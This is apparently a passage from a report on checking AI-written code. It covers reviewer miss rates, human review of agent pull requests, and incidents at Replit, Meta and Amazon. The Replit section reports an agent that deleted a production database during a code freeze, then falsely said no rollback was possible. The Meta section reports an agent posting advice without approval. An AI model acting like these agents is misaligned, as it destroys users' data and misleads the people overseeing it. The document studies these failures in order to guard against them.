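CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code, without the project around them. The reviewer OpenAI later built into its own engineering work can read the whole project and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this access helped a GPT-5 reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. New information also improved both rates for the readers in the opening section.

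OpenAI deliberately allows its reviewer to miss some errors, because programmers stop using a tool that interrupts them too often. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment roughly as follows:

value = (chance it is correct × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is incorrect × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a review comment is 80% likely to be correct, takes five minutes to check, and wastes another ten minutes if it is wrong. If missing the bug would waste an hour, the comment saves an average of 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes. If missing the bug would waste only five minutes, the comment wastes three minutes on average, so the reviewer should leave it out.

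At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent, the figure was 46%. These percentages only roughly measure the comments' accuracy, since an author may ignore a correct comment or follow a mistaken one. They also leave out errors the reviewer did not mention.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar system, in which several agents look for bugs in a pull request and then try to confirm them. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the system. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests few false alarms, although some engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it. The company doesn't report what share of bugs the system misses, and a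 person still has to approve each change.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic released a bug that several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test had missed. The company had meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because the fault appeared only in such sessions.

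The company then reran its AI reviewer on the faulty change. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This fits OpenAI's finding that reviewers need to see the surrounding project. But it is a single case, and Anthropic already knew the change was faulty, so we can't infer from this how many sound changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged.

### Measuring what AI reviewers miss

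To calculate a miss rate, researchers need patches they already know are wrong. Patches that pass SWE-bench Verified but fail SWE-ABS come close to that. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) selected 90 agent-written Django patches that had all passed the original tests. They classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mainly according to the stronger tests.

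Three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. Each reviewer received the issue and the project with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the tests used for grading. It then accepted or rejected the patch.

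| Model | Effort | Misses (of 55 wrong) | Miss rate | False alarms (of 35 correct) | False-alarm rate | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 67% | 2 | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 | 47% | 2 | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 45% | 2 | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 65% | 2 | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 | 60% | 3 | 9% | 2.7 cents |
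| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 49% | 3 | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 78% | 2 | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 | 64% | 7 | 20% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 51% | 4 | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Every model accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, and false alarms rose little or not at all, so the extra effort made the reviewers better at telling correct patches from wrong ones. The evidence is strongest for Opus, because the researchers had registered their predictions and analysis in advance. Opus rejected 13 wrong patches at high effort that it had accepted at low effort, and the reverse happened with only one. Haiku's difference was similarly clear, but Sonnet's was not statistically significant. For Opus, nearly all of the improvement came between low and medium effort.

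Even so, every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches, 12 correct and six wrong, without any recorded reasoning. No model ever rejected a patch without reasoning first. Opus's low false-alarm rate at low effort therefore comes partly from approving patches it had hardly examined.

Across all nine settings, the reviewing models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the patch wrong. A programmer who read only the verdict would have missed these descriptions. However, AI models sorted the comments into categories, and no person checked their work.

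### Whether the wrong patches were really wrong

A reviewer that describes a defect but still accepts the patch may have decided, perhaps correctly, that the issue did not require the missing behavior. The stronger tests come from the official fix, which may do more than the issue asked, as with the 42-character limit in pytest.

Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required what the failing test checked. The answer was yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, no for 32, and unclear for 14. The other 3 had no failing test because the researchers had found their faults by reading the code.

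Without the 32 patches, the miss rates at high effort are lower but still substantial, at 8 of 23 (35%) for Opus, 9 of 23 (39%) for Sonnet and 11 of 23 (48%) for Haiku. With so few patches, the advantage of high effort over low was no longer statistically supported for any model. Of the six patches that clearly broke a requirement, Opus and Sonnet each accepted one at high effort, and Haiku accepted two. Six patches are too few for a useful miss rate, and the model that sorted them was also one of the reviewers being tested. The 45% is best read as a miss rate against a strict standard. A team that only wants each issue resolved as written would probably see a lower rate.

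The researchers also corrected 11 labels after the reviews, which could have favored the reviewers. Under the original labels, the lowest miss rate was 55%, so the corrections did not create the main result.

All the patches came from Django, whose code is public, and Opus had memorized many of the official fixes. Given only the text of an issue, it reproduced every missing line of the fix for 38 of 67 issues. This did not seem to help it catch wrong patches. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches on issues whose fixes it had fully memorized and 27% on issues whose fixes it had only partly memorized. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the memorized fix, or those issues may have been harder to review. The rates for a company's private code could be quite different.

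Zax Shen, the lead author, develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI model review every change, and another of the three authors belongs to the same project. This conflict of interest is probably less of a problem than the disputed labels, because the results are unflattering to AI reviewers and the researchers published their data.

### How many errors get through successive checks

The number of wrong patches a reviewer lets through depends on its miss rate and on how many of the incoming patches are wrong. Shen and colleagues found that SWE-ABS rejects 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests. Suppose 100 such patches go to an AI reviewer that misses 45% of the wrong ones and flags 6% of the correct ones, about the same rates as Opus at high effort.

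1. Of the 16.7 wrong patches, the reviewer accepts 45%, or about 7.5.
2. Of the 83.3 correct patches, it accepts 94%, or about 78.3.
3. It therefore accepts 85.8 patches in total, and 78.3 of these, or 91%, are correct.

The general formula is

share of accepted patches that are correct = (1 − w)(1 − f) ÷ [(1 − w)(1 − f) + wm]

where *w* is the share of incoming patches that are wrong, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

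Without a reviewer, 83.3% of the patches would be correct. The reviewer raises this to 91%, but it also rejects five correct patches. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, only about two-thirds of those the same reviewer accepted would be correct. An AI reviewer's acceptance is therefore weaker evidence that a patch is correct when the agent that wrote it is less reliable.

Suppose a second reviewer with the same rates checks everything the first one accepts. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second also misses 45% of the remaining wrong patches, and about 3.4 of the original 16.7 get through. The share of accepted patches that are correct rises to nearly 96%, but the two reviewers together reject nearly 10 correct patches, up from about 5 with one reviewer.

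### Shared blind spots

Two reviewers are independent if a patch that fooled the first is no more likely than any other wrong patch to fool the second. This is seldom realistic, because the first reviewer will probably catch the obvious errors and leave mostly subtle ones for the second. Both reviewers may also have learned from similar data and misread an issue in the same way.

Two of Shen and colleagues' reviewers often accepted the same wrong patches. Haiku at high effort accepted 51% of all the wrong patches, but it accepted 21 of the 26 (81%) that Opus accepted at medium effort. Both reviewers therefore accepted 21 of the 55 wrong patches (38%), compared with about 24% if their errors had been independent. In the example above, a second reviewer that missed 81% of the 7.5 remaining wrong patches would let through about 6.1, not 3.4.

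Some of this overlap may come from tests that checked something the issue did not require, rather than from blind spots. In those cases, both models could have been right to accept the patch. The two models also come from the same company, and reviewers that differ more might overlap less. Running the same reviewer twice may add almost nothing. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of its reviews at high effort, Opus gave the same verdict every time.

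The overlap could be even greater when a model reviews its own work. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The practice seems common, although CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and respondents may have understood the question in different ways.

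OpenAI's reviewer and its Codex agent use the same underlying model. In a test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code. One possible explanation is that a model tends to overlook its own mistakes, but Codex's bugs may also be harder to find. The test could not include bugs that everyone had missed, so it may understate the problem.

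The "Save as new" patch shows how such a mistake could survive. An agent that wrongly believes a user needs both permissions will write code that requires both. If it reviews the patch with the same belief, the code will look correct, and any tests it writes will probably expect the button to be hidden from a user who can only add records. A test based on the correct rule would expose the error whichever model wrote or reviewed the patch, but someone has to think of testing the button with that kind of user.

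## How teams review changes written by agents

Test suites and AI reviewers both accept many wrong patches, so catching these errors depends largely on the people who approve an agent's pull requests. When researchers ask them, reviewers say they hold AI-written changes to a stricter standard. But researchers who separately examined review records found little or no visible human attention to many of these changes.

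### What reviewers say

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests from human developers and pull requests generated mainly by AI, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers about both.

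About 65% had less initial trust in the AI pull requests, 24% had the same trust in both kinds, and 11% had more trust in the AI ones. Their other answers differed too:

| Answer | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
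| Block approval until a remaining doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and make a note of the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The last two rows concern a part of the change that is probably fine but that the reviewer can't verify in the time available.

When checking difficult logic, 65% of respondents said they run or inspect the tests for an AI pull request, compared with 52% for a human one. But fewer consider passing tests enough to approve. That is sensible if the agent also wrote the tests, since the tests and the code may be based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

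Reviewers' own reasoning may not be a safer basis for approval. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers recognized only about half of the incorrect assertions, even though each was a single line of code. Reviewers also have to think of the critical cases before they can reason through them, such as the case of the user who could add records but not change them.

Blocking more often should reduce the number of flawed changes that get through, but it also delays sound ones. The survey can't show how these effects compare, because respondents didn't judge actual code. They may also be less strict at the end of a busy day than their answers suggest.

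### Lost cues and unclear ownership

Reviewers usually know something about a colleague who submits a change. For pull requests written by people, 78% of respondents said the author's track record affected their initial trust, and 60% said the author's experience did.

These cues are less useful when an agent wrote the code. A developer who has written good database code for years may not have read the database code an agent wrote for them this morning. Respondents seem to agree. For human pull requests, 72.5% considered how well the author knew that part of the project. For AI pull requests, only 44.1% considered how well the person who prompted the AI knew it, and 32.3% relied on the AI tool's reputation. More respondents considered the size of the change for AI pull requests (57.7%) than for human ones (45.0%).

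Reviewers also lose a useful check when an agent writes the code. A human author can explain why they chose one method over another, and a poor explanation may expose a mistake. When the logic is difficult, 70.9% of respondents said they ask a human author for clarification, but only 50.0% said they ask the person behind an AI pull request.

Some respondents cited unclear ownership, meaning that nobody has clearly taken responsibility for understanding a change and maintaining it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a search page, and the agent also changes how long the site stores old results. The reviewer asks why. If the developer can only pass the question on to the agent, the project may soon contain code that no person can explain. When asked what most often makes them stop and request more information, 29.3% of respondents chose unclear ownership for AI pull requests, compared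 with 14.6% for human ones. Technical reasons, such as missing tests, were about equally common for both.

In answer to a separate question, 158 people said that AI pull requests were harder to approve. Of these, 41% said the AI lacked knowledge of the project or its field, which was the most common explanation. Another 29% described code that looks right but has a hidden error.

### Who bears the cost of review

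An agent can produce a pull request in minutes, but somebody still has to read it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report on this imbalance in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, using other questions from the same survey, so their results come from the same people. Of the respondents, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

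Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer has to do because the submitter left out an explanation, evidence that the code works or a responsible person. Passing automated tests does not remove this debt. The gap between how respondents treated human and AI code was largest for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. If a refactoring passed the tests, 52% said they would probably accept it from a human without asking for more explanation, but only 20% said so for an AI. A refactoring has to preserve all existing behavior, which tests seldom cover completely. For security-sensitive code, few would accept a change from either a human (8%) or an AI (5%) on those terms. The effect of AI authorship may be smaller than these figures suggest, since the question about AI code always came second and mentioned a human explanation.

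Sixty-five percent of respondents said they postpone or skip AI pull requests with a vague, generic description, and 51% said the same of very large ones that the submitter has not divided into clear parts. With newcomers, respondents cared most about behavior during the review. A professional response to feedback was highly influential for 82% of them, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues point out that responding well is hard without understanding the change. However, people can ask an agent to write their replies, so this may become a weaker cue.

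Some reviewers had also stopped writing long, educational comments on submissions that looked like unedited AI output. This saves time, but a newcomer who used AI and wanted to learn may get a short checklist instead of an explanation.

### What GitHub records show

A survey can't show how often reviewers do what they describe. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined review records for 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. It also compared agents' pull requests with people's within projects where the data included both.

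| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | Human pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Most of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, and AI agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest. The low overall rate of human review seems to depend at least as much on the project as on the author. In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests whether an agent or a person had written them.

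The type of human involvement did differ between human and agent pull requests. Among reviewed pull requests in the shared projects, people reviewed 25% of the human-written ones and 8% of the agent-written ones without AI reviewers. On agent-written pull requests, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Someone who asks an agent to fix a failing test may have studied the code carefully or may only have seen that the test failed.

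The records can also understate or overstate human review. The data count no review when a person reads a change closely and approves it without a comment, but they count someone who writes only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as a human reviewer. Duma and colleagues therefore warn against treating their figures as proof that people have stopped overseeing agents.

### Whether human review is weakening

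Human review of agents' work may have become more common since 2025. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged ones had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the figure for human pull requests, about 14%.

For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agents' work gets independent review more often than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible, so they do not think such records can settle whether oversight is improving.

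*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. It reports, by contrast, that as these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments they left on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval rates for human pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

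The paper interprets this as habituation, in which reviewers start approving changes by reflex as their workload grows. But the reviewers may instead have correctly learned which agents' changes they could trust. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how many of the approved changes were wrong, and the study measured only what reviewers did. Its findings are compatible with the trend Agarwal and colleagues found, since more changes can receive a human review while each review becomes lighter.

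### A company that set out to double its output

Company records give more detail, showing who used AI and how much reviewing each person did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a public target of doubling the number of pull requests merged into the main codebase per engineer within twelve months.

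The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI tools, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as holidays or the target itself. This method is weaker than a randomized trial because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

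The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use, most of which built up gradually as developers used the tools more. By the end, the company had labeled around 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

The number of reviewers did not keep up:

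| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | About twice as many |
| Share with any human review | From 89% to 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | From about 39% to 21% |
| Share with an AI review | From about 19% to 84% |

The percentages understate the change, because the total also grew. The company now handled about 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled before. On that scale, the number without any human review rose from about 11 to 99, roughly nine times as many. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, but these made up a much smaller share of the total.

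Special trust in AI doesn't seem to have caused the decline. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, AI-labeled ones were about as likely as others to receive a human review, after allowing for size. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to reach the main codebase after the first human review. This fits the survey respondents' claim that they are stricter with AI-written code, though a team can be stricter with the AI-written changes it reads and still leave many more changes unread.

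### Whether more faults got through

One group of researchers found no signs of the simplest danger in leaving most of the code unread, which is that many faults will soon reach the product. Teams often reverse an earlier change when something has gone wrong, but the share of pull requests that did so fell slightly.

The researchers also checked what developers did after one of their changes joined the main codebase. Within seven days of an AI-labeled change, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after another change. The author was also about 5 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The difference between the two increases was too small to distinguish from zero, after both 7 and 14 days. Faulty code should lead to extra fixes but has no obvious reason to lead to extra features, so the most likely explanation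 is that people were busier in general after submitting AI-labeled changes.

This is useful evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues call the test only suggestive. They did not know which files each change had touched, so a "follow-up" fix might have had nothing to do with the earlier change. The author opened some bug fix within a week in nearly half of all cases anyway, which makes a small increase hard to see. The test also leaves out fixes by other people and faults that took more than two weeks to appear, as silent errors often do.

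The comparison with other changes also would not show whether reduced human review let more faults through in both groups. By the end of the study, there was less human review across the whole company, including for changes without an AI label.

He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. Developers may have been fixing new bugs, which would be concerning, or old ones that nobody previously had time for. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's bug tracker. The company also chose which pull requests to label, and may have favored safer changes.

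### How often agents review their own code

The company in that study used AI to review most of its pull requests. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey mentioned earlier, 47% of respondents said their organizations had agents review code those same agents had written. Kerner reports that LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, ran the survey in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it stands to gain if readers worry about overloaded reviewers or about agents that check their own work.

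In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it into the main codebase. Evidently, many of the organizations in the 47% also have people review the code.

A manual review may not involve much checking, though. Asked how well they understood the code, 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Understanding the intent is enough to notice that an agent has solved the wrong problem, but it helps much less with catching an error of detail, such as a leap-year function that fails in 2100.

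Most of these organizations would struggle to tell whether their reviews work. Only 22% of respondents said their organizations tracked defects that reached users, while 30% said theirs tracked how much AI processing they used.

### Smaller changes and disclosure rules

Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey proposed many rules for AI-written pull requests, and one of the simplest was to keep them small. In the LeadDev survey, 67% of respondents said pull requests had grown, and at the company that doubled its output, the median size rose from 35 changed lines to 61.

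None of the studies here tested a limit on the size of a change, so the best evidence for smaller changes is indirect. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues described earlier, people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, and long changes are often complex. Splitting a change also carries a risk, because two halves that each look correct may not work together, and a reviewer who sees them a week apart may not notice.

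Disclosure rules are much more common in writing. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects for policies on AI contributions and found them in 245. They added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organizations and classified all 281:

| What the policy says | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
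| Forbids it | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement, such as review or testing | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

Contributors may find these rules hard to follow. Some projects require a line in the change's record disclosing AI assistance, while others forbid the line that some agents automatically add to name themselves as co-authors. An earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), found that many used vague terms. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, asks contributors to say if "a significant portion" of their code is AI-generated, but honest contributors could easily disagree about how much is significant.

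Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which projects that adopted an AI policy had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. The policy may not be the cause, since projects that write one may already be paying closer attention to AI contributions. It is also unclear whether disclosure helps reviewers catch errors, since the experiments on provenance labels gave mixed results.

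Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures that projects take against low-quality AI submissions. Almost half involved closing pull requests quickly, and another fifth involved banning or blocking users. These measures save reviewers time, but they can also cause false alarms, because a maintainer who closes a pull request after a glance doesn't know whether the code is wrong.

### A named human owner

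Requiring a human owner addresses the problem that respondents called unclear ownership, but they seem to want more than a name. For AI pull requests, 34% wanted an explicit statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change", compared with 16% for human ones. About 13% said that a named maintenance owner was one of the most useful things to have before a review, whether a person or an AI had written the code.

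Such a statement gives the reviewer someone to question, and it may make the submitter read the code before signing. But it remains a surface cue until somebody tests it. Of the respondents, 56% said they would ask a newcomer suspected of submitting AI output to show, before the review began, that they understood the change. None of these studies measured whether changes with a committed owner contain fewer errors.

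Teams also disagree about who the owner is. The LeadDev survey described a change that one AI agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. When asked who was accountable for how the change behaved in use, 48% of respondents chose the person who had requested it and 14% chose the person who had approved it. If a team has not settled this, the requester and the approver may each assume that the other has checked the code.

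### Sorting changes by risk

Teams that can't read every change closely can focus on the most dangerous ones. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, recommends that an engineer responsible for the area review any change to payments, access permissions, database structure or the interfaces that other programs depend on, whoever wrote it. He told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company also counts the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without requesting a review have to send their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves.

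This is close to calibrated trust, because the amount of checking depends on past results. But it depends on how well the company notices defects, and an engineer whose errors go unnoticed will keep a good record. CodeRabbit also sells the kind of review that would replace the human reviewer. Gill gave no figures for how many faults get through.

Sorting by risk also requires someone to judge the risk correctly. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. For example, the "Save as new" patch changes a permission rule, so under Gill's system it should go to the engineer responsible for permissions, but it looks like a minor change to one button. A rule based on which files a change touches might catch this even if a quick reading of the description missed it.

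Agarwal and colleagues collected practitioners' arguments about reviewing changes written by agents from blogs and online forums. The practitioners expected the wait for approval to get shorter under risk-based rules and longer under rules that require a person to check every change. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

The company that doubled its output offers a partial test of the first claim. It began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, though He and colleagues do not say whether it chose them by risk. Overall waiting times then fell from their peak because fewer changes went to human reviewers. But among changes that still received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the rush.

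## Incidents in which an agent's wrong answer was acted on

The review rules in the previous section cover changes submitted as pull requests. Coding agents also answer questions and report on their own work, and people can act on those statements without review. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, the companies involved have confirmed the main events, although Amazon disputes much of the press coverage of its case.

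### Replit: a database that could be restored after all

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was experimenting with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. He had declared a code freeze, a temporary halt to changes. According to Analytics India Magazine, a file of instructions for the agent included the line "No more changes without explicit permission." The agent still ran a command that deleted his production database, which held the live data.

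The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not work for databases, and that it had destroyed every version of this one. Lemkin believed this at first and posted that he had no way to roll back. Analytics India Magazine repeated the claim as fact and added that the AI's own logs confirmed it. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the claim too, and also reported the company's statement that it had backups.

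By July 19, Lemkin had found that the rollback worked. His posts about this appear in a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The false statement could have made the loss permanent, because someone who believes data is gone has no reason to try restoring it, and many services eventually delete old backups.

Lemkin had little to lose by trying the rollback, and the documentation would have helped him less. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's description of the feature, in which a rollback includes "any database changes". But the same passage refers to the "development environment", so a careful reader could still have doubted that a rollback covered a production database.

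In its reply, the agent made two claims that need different checks, one about Replit's system and one about its own actions. The documentation or a trial can show whether rollback works for databases, but someone has to inspect the backups to find out whether the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data, according to SFist (2025). Detecting a made-up report requires checking the underlying records, because documentation doesn't show what happened.

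Many articles quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when it saw an empty database, but this is weak evidence of why it ran the command. A language model can write a plausible explanation of its earlier output whether or not it is true, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or not known about the available options. The answer would have looked the same to him in both cases.

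Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. In his statement, which LatestLY reproduces, he said that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. Replit therefore began separating development databases from those that hold live data. It also improved the rollback system and announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

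Separating the databases is a stronger protection than the code freeze was. The freeze depended on the agent following a written instruction, but an agent without access to live data can't delete it even if it ignores every instruction. None of these changes would stop an agent from giving a false report, but an easier rollback makes that particular report easier to test.

### Meta: wrong advice on an internal forum

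In March 2026, The Information reported a security incident at Meta, based on internal messages and an incident report. Together with later coverage, its account gives this sequence:

1. A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. An engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze the question.
3. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.
4. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong.
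5. For almost two hours, some Meta employees had access to company and user data that they had no permission to see.

Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

Headlines called the agent "rogue", which fits its unapproved post better than the exposure of data, because an engineer, not the agent, changed the system. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, stressed in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) that the agent only answered a question, and said that the incident would not have happened if the engineer had known better or "did other checks".

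According to Clayton, a disclaimer at the bottom of the answer identified it as automated, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. The employee still followed the wrong advice. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which people often recognized AI-written answers without finding the errors in them. One incident can't show how often people follow wrong advice despite a label, and some readers may have ignored the advice because of the label.

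Posting the answer without approval also denied the engineer who had requested the analysis a chance to catch the error first. But an approval step would have helped only if the engineer had spotted the mistake or decided not to share the answer. The Verge says it is unclear whether the engineer planned to post it anyway. Other forum readers could have corrected the answer, as they might on Stack Overflow, but they would have had to do so before somebody acted on it.

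Neither Meta nor these news reports have said what the question was or what the agent advised, so we can't judge how easy the mistake was to find. Because the change gave people access to data, it might have helped to try it on a test system and list who could then read what. The reports also don't explain how Meta noticed the exposure. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that a security review followed, but Clayton's statement to The Verge mentions no change to the agent or to the rules for using it.

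### Amazon: advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website had several outages in early March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times count of four serious incidents in one week. During one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours.

A briefing note for a meeting about the Amazon outages, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) cites CNBC's reporting that a reference to generative AI was removed before the meeting.

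Amazon responded in a public statement that the outages reviewed at the meeting were unrelated to each other, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the outage that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different periods. The briefing note covered a pattern over several months, which Roytburg says went back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement covers a few outages in a single week. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to earlier incidents even if only one outage that week involved an AI tool.

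Amazon also says the cause of the one outage was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let an engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. That reasonably describes what most needed fixing, since better limits would also contain mistakes that don't involve AI. But the engineer was following the tool's advice, so the advice was part of the cause too. Amazon doesn't say which outage this was, and its statement doesn't connect the advice to the six-hour failure.

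Retrieved documentation usually helps an assistant that has learned outdated information, as the GitChameleon tests showed, but here the documentation itself was out of date. Someone who opens an old wiki page may notice the date of the last edit or a reference to a system the company no longer uses, but an assistant's summary can leave out those clues. To catch the error, the engineer would probably have had to compare the advice with the current system or ask the team that ran it. Amazon has not said whether the engineer did either.

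Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, but accounts of what else changed differ. According to the Ars Technica headline, senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. CNBC, as cited by Roytburg, reported that the executive in charge, Dave Treadwell, had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Extra steps for all critical changes, whether or not anyone used AI, would be consistent with both Treadwell's promise and Amazon's denial, but the public statements don't confirm that this is what changed.

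### Why three incidents do not give a rate

These incidents prove that an agent's wrong answer can lead to real harm, and they show some of the steps in between, but not how often this happens. Suppose a company has one such outage a month. If its engineers follow an agent's advice 1,000 times a month, the rate of outages per piece of advice is a hundred times higher than if they follow it 100,000 times. The news story would be the same in both cases, and none of the three companies has published how often its engineers follow an agent's advice.

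The count of harmful cases is incomplete too. Journalists hear about outages and data exposures, but even the company may never notice when a wrong answer causes a silent error.

We would also need a comparison with advice from people. Engineers followed mistaken colleagues and old wiki pages long before they had AI agents, and a person could have done everything Meta's agent did. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying, after a separate incident in February 2026, that the company had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools". That may be true, but nobody outside Amazon can check it without published figures.

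### How often an agent's reports are wrong

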